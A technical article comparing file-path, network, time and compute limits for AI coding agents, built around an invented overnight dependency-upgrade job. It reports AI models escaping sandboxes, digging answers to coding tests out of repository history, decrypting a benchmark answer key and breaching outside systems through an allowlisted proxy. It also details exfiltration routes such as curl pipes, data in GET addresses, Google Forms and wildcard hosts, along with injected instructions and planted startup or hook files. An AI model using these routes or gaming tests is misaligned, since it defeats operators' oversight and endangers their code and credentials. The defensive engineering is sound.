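# Time budgets, compute budgets and network allowlists for AI agents, compared with file-path limits

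## What can be limited in an agent's run, and where the limit is enforced

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model issues a command or a tool call, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result, until the model stops or something stops it. Many agents write and test software by running ordinary commands on a real computer. The operator can restrict which files the agent's processes touch, how long the run lasts, how much computation it uses and which other machines it contacts. Engineers call outgoing traffic to other machines egress, and an environment with these kinds of restrictions a sandbox.

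In this invented example, a company keeps a private Python repository that depends on about forty outside packages. At 7 p.m., a developer tells an agent to upgrade all of them, fix whatever breaks, and push a branch for review by 8 a.m. the next day. The test suite takes twelve minutes. The agent has a virtual machine, a copy of the repository and a token for the company's git server, and nobody will check on it until morning.

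### The loop, and the processes underneath it

The harness is the program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and by default the loop ends only when the model returns a final message.

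Codex's basic tool runs a shell command. The model supplies the command, a working directory and a timeout in milliseconds, so it chooses how long each command may run unless the harness sets a maximum.

Most of what happens when a command runs is invisible to the model. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness starts a new process for each tool call. That process can start others. Suppose the overnight agent runs one line that upgrades a package. The installer downloads an archive and may run a build script written by the package's author. The script may call a compiler, which starts further programs. The model gets back a few lines of text reporting success.

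Hong (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran ten agent frameworks on the same eleven coding tasks and traced every program the Linux kernel started. The number of programs started per tool call ranged from 3.0 in CAMEL to 117.2 in MetaGPT, though part of that gap may arise because Hong used each framework's own definition of a tool call. Even at 3.0, a harness that logs one command per tool call records only a fraction of the programs that ran.

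### Four limits and the quantity each one bounds

A file-path limit restricts which files and directories an agent's processes may read or write. Similarly, an egress allowlist restricts which network destinations they may contact. A time budget limits the elapsed time of a single command or the whole run. A compute budget limits consumption, and the operator must choose what to count: tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), model calls, tool calls, processor time, memory or money.

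None of these quantities is a reliable measure of the others. In Hong's runs, the agents spent between roughly 47% and 78% of the time waiting for the model to reply, so an hour on the clock can contain very little work by the local processor. Zheng and colleagues also found low processor use in 144 software tasks, averaging 13.2% of one core with one model and 7.6% with another. Memory use was about 185 MB between commands but rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB during test runs and package installations, which are the two things the overnight agent will do most. Hong reports that peak memory was also only weakly related to subprocess count, with a rank correlation of 0.13 (1 would mean that they always rise together).

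The number of tool calls is also a poor guide to how long a run will take. In the Claude sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) covers, calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of all tool calls but 92% of total tool-call time. An operator who caps a run at 200 calls can therefore hardly predict when it will finish.

The counters are also in different places. When the model is remote, an agent uses up tokens and money on the model provider's servers, but it uses up memory and processor time on the machine that runs the commands, so no single counter covers both.

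### What the limits have to withstand

The harms come from three sources, and a limit that copes with one may be useless against another.

The simplest risk is a mistake. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project, describes an agent that is asked to set up GitHub authentication and reads the user's stored passwords "to save you a step". Nobody meant harm, but the passwords are now in the model's context. The overnight agent might similarly run a cleanup command one directory too high.

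Prompt injection occurs when an agent finds instructions in material it reads and follows them as if its user had written them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as the main threat to coding agents and lists repositories, pull requests, git histories and agent instruction files as possible sources. An agent that upgrades forty packages will read many changelogs written by strangers, and one of them could contain an instruction to post the repository's secrets to some address.

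The remaining source is an agent that pursues its task by means nobody intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The largest case so far is the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI models during an evaluation in July 2026. On the overnight job, an agent doing what the developer asked might find that a new release fails a test and install a patched copy from an unknown website.

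Anthropic divides the risks differently, into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Mistakes count as user misuse or model misbehaviour, depending on whether the user or the model was careless. The external attacker category rightly covers more than prompt injection, because a malicious build script can do harm without the model's help. The script runs as one of the agent's processes, with the same access they have, so it can be contained by limits on processes but not by limits on the model's intentions.

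### Four places to put a limit

An operator can write a limit into the prompt, such as "do not contact any site except our package server". This makes the model more likely to stay within the limit, but nothing in the computer enforces it. Anthropic says that measures at the level of the model shape what an agent tends to do, not what it is able to do. How reliably they work varies widely. On one prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases after a hundred adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting in a prompt that told Claude, among routine setup steps, to read a credentials file and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing unusual about it for the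 model to notice.

The prompt should still describe the limits. Codex inserts a description of file permissions, network access and writable folders, which presumably keeps the agent from wasting calls on actions that will fail. The description only covers restrictions that other software enforces.

Every tool call passes through the **harness**, which can block, time or count it. The harness is the obvious place to count model calls and tokens, but it is a bad place to control what commands do. NVIDIA points out that the harness can no longer monitor a command once a subprocess takes over. For example, a harness that blocks the download program `curl` will still run a Python script that opens the same connection.

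A sandbox may also not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool but not to tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own protection. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for attaching outside tools to an agent.) Many harnesses can also ask a person for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Anthropic's telemetry showed users approving roughly 93% of such requests, which suggests that many were not reading them. When an agent runs unattended overnight, no one is available to approve requests.

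**The operating system.** The harness launches each command with reduced permissions, and the operating system applies the same restrictions to every process the command starts, directly or indirectly. The installer, the build script and the compiler in the overnight example all inherit them. macOS does this with Seatbelt, and Linux has several mechanisms, including bubblewrap and seccomp. Linux can also limit memory and processor time with control groups, or cgroups, which treat a tree of processes as one unit. An operator can set a soft memory threshold at which the kernel slows the group down, set a hard one at which it kills processes, or kill the whole group at once.

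In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a network limit that looked as if the operating system enforced it but relied on programs to comply. His first prototype had to work without administrator rights, so it couldn't use firewall rules. Instead, it set environment variables (named settings that a process inherits from its parent) to direct programs' web traffic to a dead address, and placed dummy versions of the remote-login tools so that they would run instead of the real ones. This stopped most ordinary tools, but any program that ignored the variables or opened a network connection directly got through, including harmless software. Wiesen calls the arrangement "only advisory". The final version runs commands under a separate Windows user account and has the firewall block that account's outbound traffic, so setup now needs administrator rights.

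**A machine outside the sandbox** can enforce limits without the agent tampering with them, because the agent has no process there. A gateway can drop traffic, a model provider can cut off an account that reaches its spending cap, and a host can switch off a virtual machine at a set time, whatever is going on inside. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, the virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the machine's own kernel and would survive even if the agent gained full control inside. However, an outside machine can act only on what reaches it, and its software can have faults too. Anthropic found that the standard components held up across its products and that the component that failed was a proxy it had written itself.

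### A scale for how hard a limit is to get round

The word "sandboxed" covers all of these arrangements, so it is nearly useless for judging one. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (March 2026) instead scores a product separately on seven layers, including resource limits, the filesystem boundary and the network boundary. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength and another from 0 to 3 for granularity, or how fine the control is. On the granularity scale, an on/off switch scores 1, a list of permitted destinations scores 2, and rules that depend on the content of a request score 3. The examples below come from the project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

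| Strength | Level | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing restricts the process | Open network; no caps |
| 1 | Cooperative | The process can ignore or undo the limit | Proxy settings in environment variables; a list of forbidden commands |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program applies the limit; the process cannot get round it from inside, but the operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic by forced redirection; a session that ends after a fixed time |
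| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The operating system's kernel applies the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A kernel network filter; cgroup caps on memory and processor time |
| 4 | Structural | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox, or hardware enforces the boundary | No network device; a virtual machine with fixed memory |

Wiesen's prototype scores 1 on the network layer under these rules. A sentence in the prompt can't score higher than that either.

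The step from 1 to 2 matters most because it separates limits that the agent's processes can ignore from limits they cannot. The higher steps are less clear because they combine resistance to the agent with resistance to the operator. An administrator can raise a cgroup's memory cap while the group is running, so the 3 for cgroups seems generous by the guide's own definition. Under the guide, any escape hatch also caps a layer at 1. Yet the taxonomy gives Claude Code a 3 for both files and network, although Anthropic describes a process outside the product's sandbox that decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox.

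TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that nearly all of the taxonomy's entries rest on documentation rather than hands-on tests. The taxonomy is also a version 1.0 awaiting community review, so its product scores are best used as a list of things to check. They do show how uneven one product can be. Claude Code has no entry for resource limits, while E2B, a cloud sandbox service, gets a 4 for resource limits and a 2 for its network boundary.

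### Names, proxies and mirrors

Three pieces of network machinery bear on the overnight job.

To connect to `pypi.org`, the public registry of Python packages, a program first needs its numeric address, which it gets from DNS, the system that turns host names into addresses. The program queries a nearby server, called a resolver. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries other servers, ending with one that the domain's owner controls. A lookup is therefore a small outgoing message that can leave the sandbox even if no connection follows. For this reason, NVIDIA recommends restricting agents to designated, trusted resolvers.

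A proxy is a program outside the sandbox that receives the agent's outgoing requests and forwards only those the rules permit. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a design for Claude Code in which the sandboxed processes have no internet connection of their own. They reach the proxy through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same computer, and the proxy checks each requested domain against the allowlist. Programs therefore cannot reach the internet by ignoring their proxy settings, which was possible in Wiesen's prototype.

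A package mirror is an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and serves copies of them. With a mirror, the overnight agent's sandbox needs no route to `pypi.org`. It needs to reach only the mirror, the git server and, if the harness also runs inside the sandbox, the model provider. However, the mirror can reach the internet and makes requests there on the agent's behalf.

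## What file-path limits stop and what they leave open

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open, change or delete a file. The kernel checks whether the process has permission, and a file-path limit makes that check stricter for the agent's processes.

### How the kernel applies a path rule

On Linux, both Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the disk. Linux assembles the folders a process can see from pieces called mounts, and bubblewrap sets up new mounts before the command starts. It can mount most of the disk read-only and the project folder writable, and leave other folders out. Every process the command starts gets the same view. A write outside the project fails with the error "Read-only file system".

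This method has a side effect because a mount can only cover a path that already exists. To stop a command from creating a new settings file, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file at that path while the command runs, then removes it. Anthropic warns that if something kills the session first, the empty files stay behind and later attempts to save settings there fail. An operator who enforces a time budget by killing the harness will probably find some of these files.

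Landlock, another Linux kernel feature, restricts file access without creating a new view of the disk. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations it needs there, and the kernel then refuses it other file access. Its children inherit the restriction, and none of them can lift it. Codex uses Landlock as a fallback on systems that don't support its usual method, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. On macOS, Seatbelt enforces a written profile of permitted operations. Codex generates a profile for the user's chosen mode and runs each command under it.

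The mechanisms also differ in when they look up the forbidden paths. On macOS, Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program that can wrap any process, checks its built-in list of forbidden paths at every write, so it also protects repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, Anthropic says, the runtime builds the list once at launch. The list reliably covers the top of the project, but the runtime scans only shallowly for nested copies of the forbidden paths and misses anything that the session creates later. If the overnight agent cloned a dependency's source code to find a bug, it could then write to the clone's hooks folder, which holds scripts that git runs automatically. Codex has a similar weakness on Linux. It searches for files that match a pattern rule, such as "deny every `.env` file", before the sandbox starts, so a matching file that appears later presumably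 escapes the rule.

### Why reading and writing get different rules

Development tools write to few places, mostly the project, a temporary folder and some caches. They read from many more, including compilers, shared libraries, certificates and settings. Restricting writes to a few paths therefore breaks little, but restricting reads that tightly can break a build in ways that take hours to diagnose. Unlike a bad write, which does damage immediately, a read does harm only once the information is sent somewhere.

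Codex's permission profiles, which are still in beta, have three levels of file access. `read` lets commands read files and list folders. `write` also lets them create, change, rename and delete files. `deny` blocks all access. A rule for a more specific path overrides a broader one, so an operator can make a project writable and still hide one file inside it.

OpenAI deliberately let the Windows version of Codex read broadly. Wiesen explains that a write succeeds there only if both the user and a special identity that OpenAI created for the sandbox have permission, while a read needs only the user's permission. When OpenAI moved commands to a separate user account so that the firewall could block them, that account could no longer read the developer's own folder, because Windows hides users' folders from each other. Instead of keeping this stricter read limit, OpenAI added a setup step to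 remove it, since Codex is supposed to read whatever the developer can.

### Current defaults

Both products still let commands read files outside the project by default.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, commands can write to the working directory, a temporary folder and any directories the user has added. They can read the entire computer "except certain denied directories", and Anthropic points out that the readable files include credential files. There is no built-in list of credentials to hide. The setting `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` blocks access to home directories and other places that hold user files. An operator can also write the rule by hand. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives an example that blocks the home directory and then readmits the project, written as `.`. The example works only in the project's settings file, because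 in the user's settings file `.` means a different folder and the project becomes unreadable.

The Claude Code sandbox covers only shell commands. A sandbox rule that stops the command `cat` from reading a password file doesn't stop Claude's built-in Read tool from reading it, because that tool follows separate permission rules. Hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at certain events) and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead. Claude may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and in the mode that skips permission prompts, it does so without asking for approval. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries. Even so, Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs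 and advises running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

Codex starts with its sandbox on. Wiesen describes the default as reading "almost anywhere" and writing only in the workspace, with no internet access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also lists temporary folders such as `/tmp` as writable, and lists `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the workspace as read-only. If macOS can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command. Users can also restrict what Codex reads. A sample profile in OpenAI's documentation denies access to the whole disk, then allows the workspace and a minimal set of system paths that common tools need.

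OpenAI bars its employees from running agents without a sandbox, but the sample settings in its May 2026 account of its internal controls make all of `~/development` writable (OpenAI, 2026). This reduces the approvals needed when a task spans several projects and also lets an agent fixing one repository rewrite every other repository in the folder.

### What write rules prevent

If the overnight agent runs its cleanup command one directory too high, the kernel blocks every deletion outside the writable folders, but the command can still delete the working files inside the repository. Codex protects the `.git` folder by default, so the developer can restore the last commit. Claude Code protects only parts of that folder, so the developer might have to fetch a fresh copy from the git server.

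Write rules also stop an attacker from using the agent to plant files that do harm later, when another program uses them with the developer's full permissions. NVIDIA lists the usual targets outside a workspace. The shell runs `~/.zshrc` every time somebody opens a terminal. The git settings file can redirect data to an address the attacker chooses. A fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin` might run in place of the real one.

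Some of these files sit inside the project, where the agent is supposed to write. For example, an agent might follow an instruction injected into a changelog and add a hook to the project's `.claude` settings. The write itself is harmless, but at the next session the harness reads the settings and runs the hook outside the sandbox. NVIDIA notes that if the file reaches the shared repository, it can affect everyone who clones the repository.

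Claude Code blocks commands from writing to most of its own configuration, to shell startup files and editor settings in the working directory, and to git's hooks and configuration. No permission rule can exempt any of these paths. The list also covers the files that would turn the project into a "bare" git repository, in which git looks for its configuration in the top folder. Git configuration can name programs to run, so a file called `config` in that folder could start one.

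The lists are specific to each product. Codex's list of protected folders omits `.claude`, and Anthropic's omits `.codex`, so in a team that uses both products, an agent running in one can plant a file for the other. Anthropic's list of protected project files also omits `CLAUDE.md`, the file of standing instructions that Claude reads at the start of a session. NVIDIA says instruction files should be protected too, because an attacker can use them to steer the agent for as long as the files remain.

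No list of file paths can cover all the code that will run later, because the agent's job is to write that code. OpenAI warns that scripts and build steps written inside the sandbox may run outside it. The overnight agent pushes a branch, and many companies have a build server that tests each new branch as soon as it arrives. That server could run the agent's code, with the server's credentials and network access, hours before the developer reads it. The remedy is to restrict the build server, which a file rule on the agent's machine can't do.

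### A leak in which every file access is permitted

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of a harm that involves no forbidden file. A user asks Codex to fix a bug described in a GitHub issue. According to the issue, a certain command causes an error, and the reader should run it and report the output. The command uses `git show HEAD` to print the latest commit and `curl` to post it to an outside server.

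The shell starts two processes. Git reads the commit from the `.git` folder, as it must for almost any task in the repository, and passes the text to `curl` through a pipe, which is a channel in memory. `curl` reads its own program files and some certificates, then opens a connection and sends the text. Neither process writes a file. A file-path rule that limits the agent to the project and the system's tools would permit every step.

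Although OpenAI describes the loss as the last commit message, `git show` also prints the lines that the commit changed. In a private repository those lines are source code, and a slightly longer command could send the rest of the code.

A stricter read rule can't fix this, because the agent needs to read the code it is working on. The kernel checks each file access separately and keeps no record that the text in the pipe came from a private repository. Only a limit on the connection can stop the command and still let the agent work. Codex blocks network access by default, so `curl` fails.

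Path rules don't control two other routes. Programs often keep credentials in environment variables, which sandboxed commands in Claude Code inherit by default, so hiding `~/.aws/credentials` does little if the same key is also in a variable. Whatever the agent reads also goes to the model provider as part of the next prompt, and Anthropic says that isolation doesn't change this. An operator who is not allowed to share certain files with the provider therefore needs a read rule even when every other destination is blocked.

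### Whether each limit needs the other

Anthropic argued in a 2025 post that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The post gives no experimental evidence for this argument. Its only figure, an 84% cut in permission prompts from sandboxing in internal use, mostly measures convenience.

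The issue-text example supports the first half. A strict read rule would protect the SSH keys even with an open network, but it wouldn't protect the repository. The argument is weaker for a public project on a machine with no secrets, because there is little to steal. Even then, an open network lets the agent download malware or attack other machines.

Without file-path limits, a command can get around a network block. Suppose a sandbox blocks all connections but lets commands write anywhere. An injected command could add a line to `~/.zshrc`, which would run with full network access when the developer next opens a terminal outside the sandbox. Newer versions of Claude Code have a setting that turns off file isolation but keeps the network rules. Anthropic's documentation warns that a command could then edit startup files or Claude Code's own settings to widen its access on the next run,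 and recommends the setting only for trusted workloads.

However, the attack works only if some process outside the network limit later uses the altered file. A laptop always has such processes when the sandbox surrounds individual commands. The overnight agent, by contrast, has a virtual machine to itself. If a gateway outside that machine filters its traffic, it also filters the traffic of any new terminal inside the machine, so the altered `.zshrc` gains the attacker nothing. The remaining risk comes from whatever leaves the machine, such as the pushed branch or files in a folder shared with the developer's computer. So I'd narrow the second half of Anthropic's claim to say that a network limit needs write protection for every file that a process outside the limit will run or load.

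An operator can undo both limits by carelessly allowing a single file path. Docker, a common program for running containers, accepts commands through a socket at `/var/run/docker.sock`, and an operator may allow that path so that tests can start a database. But the Docker service runs outside the sandbox, and Anthropic says access to its socket effectively gives access to the host.

### What NVIDIA requires and what it only recommends

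NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, calls three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- blocking network access except to known-good destinations
- blocking writes outside the workspace
- blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are, with no option for the user to approve an exception

It recommends but does not require blocking reads outside the workspace. Its other recommendations are to sandbox the whole development environment and everything it starts, give the sandbox its own kernel, keep secrets out of the agent's reach and supply them only when needed, and clear out old sandboxes before code and secrets build up in them. It also calls for a fresh approval for every action that breaks the isolation rules. Claude Code's option to allow a network host and not ask again does not meet that standard.

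The ranking makes sense if the network limit holds, since a secret the agent can't send out does little harm. But an agent that does useful work nearly always has some permitted destination, and Anthropic warns that any allowed traffic can leak data the agent can read. For an unattended run, I would treat the read rule as mandatory too. It takes some setup time, but it still protects the developer's passwords if the network limit fails.

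Neither list contains a time or compute budget. NVIDIA wrote the guidance mainly to counter prompt injection and leaves users to deal with inaccurate output, so the guidance doesn't cover an agent that spends all night repeating a failed test.

### File rules for the overnight job

The rules below apply to the commands the overnight agent runs inside its virtual machine. The agent installs the new packages in a folder inside the repository, so the installation needs no write access elsewhere except to temporary files.

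| Path | Read | Write | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository files, installed packages, temporary folder | Yes | Yes | The upgrade and the tests need them |
| `.git`, apart from the next row | Yes | Yes | Committing writes here |
| `.git/hooks` and `.git/config` | Yes | No | They can make git run other programs |
| Agent, editor and container settings, for all products the team uses | Yes | No | Other programs load them later, outside the sandbox |
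| Build-server instructions | Yes | No | The server may follow them before anyone reviews the branch |
| `.env` files | No | No | Tests can use dummy values |
| System folders and the Python installation | Yes | No | Tools need them |
| Home directory apart from the repository | No | No | It holds credentials and startup files |

The second row departs from Codex's default, which makes all of `.git` read-only. Under that default, the agent would finish the upgrade and then need approval to commit it when nobody is there to approve it.

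The git token needs separate treatment because the agent has to use it but shouldn't be able to read it. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder and have its proxy insert the real token in requests to chosen hosts. In Anthropic's cloud version, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the token and also checks that each push goes to the configured branch.

The operator should test these rules before leaving for the night. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the home directory, which should fail. The request has to go through Claude because commands the operator types usually run outside the sandbox. Another useful test is to ask Claude for a hidden file twice, once with a shell command and once with the built-in Read tool, since different rules cover the two.

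### Eight harms against the four limits

The table assumes that each limit works as intended. "No" means that the limit does nothing useful against that harm.

| Harm | File-path limit | Egress allowlist | Time budget | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes files outside the project | Stops it | No | No | No |
| Agent deletes files inside the project | Saves only protected paths | No | No | No |
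| Agent alters settings that later run outside the sandbox | Stops it for protected paths | No | No | No |
| Agent sends out source code or a secret | Only for files it cannot read | Stops it, unless a permitted destination passes the data on | No; sending takes seconds | No |
| Agent publishes a package to a public registry | Only by hiding the publishing credential | Stops it if no permitted route accepts uploads | No | No |
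| A command loops forever | No | No | Stops it | Stops it if the budget counts what the loop uses |
| Agent runs up a large model bill | No | No; the model provider must stay reachable | Limits it loosely | Stops it if the budget counts tokens or money |
| Agent attacks another machine | No | Stops it for machines that it cannot reach | Shortens the attack | May reduce the number of attempts |

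## Choosing the destinations on an egress allowlist

An egress allowlist protects a private repository only if no attacker can collect data from a destination on it, so the choice of entries matters as much as the software that enforces them. Rather than guess which hosts a task needs, a developer can more safely start with an empty list, record the hosts the task requests, and question each request before adding an entry.

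### Recording what the task asks for

Docker Sandboxes run an agent in a small virtual machine on the developer's computer. Their Locked Down preset permits no destinations. Docker's *Local policy* says this blocks even the model provider, so an agent whose harness runs inside the sandbox can't start. The model provider is therefore usually the first entry on the allowlist.

The developer then runs a short version of the task during the day and collects the refused requests. For the overnight job, the agent could upgrade three of the forty packages and run the tests once. When the firewall around GitHub's Copilot cloud agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate product for running agents as automated repository jobs, has a command that counts refused requests by host.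 The sample output in GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* shows three refused requests to npm's JavaScript registry and two to `pypi.org`.

A single run rarely reveals every host a task needs. `pip`, the Python package installer, gets a package's file list from `pypi.org` and then downloads the files from `files.pythonhosted.org`. If the firewall blocks the first request, `pip` stops and the second host never appears in the log. The developer has to add an entry, run the task again and repeat until the task finishes.

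A refused request shows only that some program tried to connect. Many tools send error or usage reports to their makers and work just as well when those reports are blocked. Coder's sample allowlist for Claude Code has a comment on each line that separates required hosts, such as the model API, from recommended ones, such as an error-tracking service. The log may also contain an attacker's address if the agent read a changelog containing malicious instructions during the trial. Copilot shows the command that made the request, which helps because a request from `curl` halfway through a test run is more suspicious than one from `pip`.

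The log also misses traffic that doesn't pass through the filter. Copilot's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers. In Claude Code's cloud version, connectors to outside tools send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also says that storing a secret for a host generally opens that host at any access level. The developer should list these destinations by hand and turn off the connectors that the job doesn't need.

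### Four questions about each candidate

The developer should start with what data could leave through the host, and who could read it there. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a security vendor, suggests checking for several warning signs:

- The service gives customers their own addresses and lets them watch the traffic that arrives.
- It accepts uploads from anyone with an API key, so an injected instruction could supply the attacker's key.
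- Anyone can create a place there for others to submit data, such as an online form.
- Somebody without an established reputation controls the domain.

Any one of these means that an attacker could be the person receiving the data.

An egress allowlist also affects what can come into the sandbox. A package registry delivers code that will run in the sandbox, and a code-hosting site delivers text that the agent will read. PromptArmor notes that an attacker who has already misled an agent can use GitHub content to send it further instructions.

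The agent may also be able to change things at the destination. For example, it could push to a git server, publish a release to a registry, or delete a database through a cloud provider's API. Whether it can do so depends on the credentials in the sandbox as well as on the address. Without a publishing credential, the overnight agent can't release a bad version of the company's own packages.

It is easy to forget to check what a destination can itself reach. Many internal services, such as package mirrors, have an internet connection that the sandbox lacks. In the July 2026 incident, an OpenAI model got out through a vulnerable package proxy on its sandbox's allowlist. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) concludes that permitted services become part of what an agent can attack. A mirror that can fetch only from `pypi.org` is therefore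 a better entry than one that can fetch from any address.

### Why a read-only request still carries data out

In Codex cloud, which runs Codex on OpenAI's machines, an operator can restrict the agent's web requests to three methods: `GET`, which asks for a page; `HEAD`, which asks for information about the page without its contents; and `OPTIONS`, which asks what the server supports. This blocks `POST`, `PUT`, `PATCH` and `DELETE`, which send or change data. The restriction would have stopped the command in OpenAI's example that posts the latest commit to an outside server.

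Allowing only `GET` and `HEAD` requests doesn't stop an agent from sending data out, because the agent can put the data in the address. For example, it could request `https://collector.example/?d=` followed by a password. The server may answer "not found", but it has already received the password and has probably saved it in a log. Many servers accept addresses several thousand characters long, so an agent could send a whole source file in a series of requests.

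An attacker can collect stolen data through a reputable host. Google Forms lets people put answers to a form into a web address, and PromptArmor describes how an attacker can use this to collect data through `GET` requests to `docs.google.com`. An agent with only read access to that host could still submit the company's code to the attacker's form.

Restricting HTTP methods is still worthwhile on hosts where strangers can't see incoming requests. If an agent puts a secret in an address at `pypi.org`, the secret ends up in the registry operators' logs, which is bad, but it doesn't normally reach an attacker. The restriction also prevents most uploads, including new packages. But it can't apply to a git server, because git over HTTPS uses `POST` even to fetch code.

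### Shared hosts

A host name identifies who runs a service but not whose account a request will use. `github.com` serves the company's repositories and everybody else's. If the allowlist includes it, an attacker can inject an instruction to upload private code to a public repository or gist. Hiding the company's GitHub token doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can include their own token in the instruction. npm carries a similar risk, because anyone with a free account can publish there.

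Wildcards are also risky for cloud storage because each customer can have a separate host name. Suppose a test needs a file from `company-data.s3.amazonaws.com`, one customer's storage area on Amazon's S3 service. A developer who allows `*.s3.amazonaws.com` to save trouble also allows `attacker.s3.amazonaws.com`. The owner of a storage area can log requests to it, so even read-only access can leak data.

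Vendors handle these hosts very differently in their ready-made lists. GitHub's *Copilot allowlist reference* names twenty individual storage accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud and limits `storage.googleapis.com`, Google's storage host, to particular folders such as `/pub-packages/`. The optional list in GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* allows all of `storage.googleapis.com` and `*.s3.amazonaws.com`. Since version 0.35.0, Docker's Balanced preset has allowed `*.blob.core.windows.net`, which covers Azure customers' file storage in general. But GitHub's list also allows `*.githubusercontent.com`, which serves files from public repositories that anyone can create.

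A proxy that distinguishes between accounts can make a shared host much safer. Claude Code's cloud version sends GitHub traffic through a dedicated proxy, which serves API requests only for the repositories attached to the session. It blocks downloads of source archives from other repositories, even public ones. Anthropic earlier described the proxy as also checking that each push went to the configured branch, but according to the current documentation, it doesn't limit which branches a push can update. Users have to set that restriction on GitHub.

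### Narrowing an entry by host, method and path

Once a host has passed the four questions, the developer should allow only the parts of it that the task needs. The Copilot firewall accepts both domain and URL entries. In GitHub's example, the domain entry `packages.contoso.corp` covers that host and its subdomains, such as `prod.packages.contoso.corp`, but not `artifacts.contoso.corp`. The URL entry `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` allows only encrypted requests to that exact host for the `project-1` folder and anything below it.

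HTTPS encrypts the path, so the firewall can read little more than the host name. To apply a path rule in Agentic Workflows, the firewall has to decrypt the traffic. GitHub's *Network Permissions* advises turning on decryption only when a job needs it. For a host that the company runs itself, the server's own access rules may serve the same purpose. For example, the git server can give the agent a token that is valid for one repository.

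The same entry can also match different domains in different products. In both GitHub products, `github.com` covers every subdomain, including `gist.github.com`. GitLab lists `gitlab.com` and `*.gitlab.com` separately, which suggests that a plain name there matches only that exact domain. If so, a developer who copies `github.com` from a GitLab configuration into Agentic Workflows would also permit all its subdomains.

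OpenAI's preset allowlist for Codex cloud presumably covers subdomains of the domains it lists, because it contains `pythonhosted.org` but not `files.pythonhosted.org`, which `pip` needs. If so, the `google.com` entry also allows access to Google Forms, and the `azure.com` entry also allows access to `cloudapp.azure.com`, where PromptArmor says any customer can register a name for a virtual machine.

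Some products let an operator block particular hosts within a broader allowed domain. In Agentic Workflows, a blocked domain takes precedence over an allowed one, so an operator could allow `github.com` and block `gist.github.com`. This removes one way of uploading to a stranger's account but leaves public repositories and their issue pages reachable. Agentic Workflows also replaces links to unlisted domains in sanitized text with "(redacted)", so a broader allowlist lets more links through, and a link can carry data in its address.

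### Moving downloads to a set-up phase

A destination needed only during set-up doesn't need an allowlist entry if access to it is cut off before the agent starts. Codex cloud runs a set-up script with full internet access and then starts the agent, which has no internet access unless the operator allows some. Vercel, a cloud company, lets programs change a sandbox's network rules while the sandbox is running. A script can install packages under the default rule, `allow-all`, and switch to `deny-all` before it starts the agent. If the script doesn't switch, the agent has unrestricted internet access.

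Set-up is risky because packages' build scripts can usually contact any machine at that stage. Copilot's firewall doesn't cover set-up steps. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* warns that the set-up script runs outside the sandbox while the environment variables contain access tokens belonging to the user who started the job. A malicious package could steal those tokens before the agent has done anything. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code lowers this risk for network secrets by having a proxy outside the virtual machine add them to requests. Claude Code connects to that proxy only after set-up, so set-up requests never receive the secrets.

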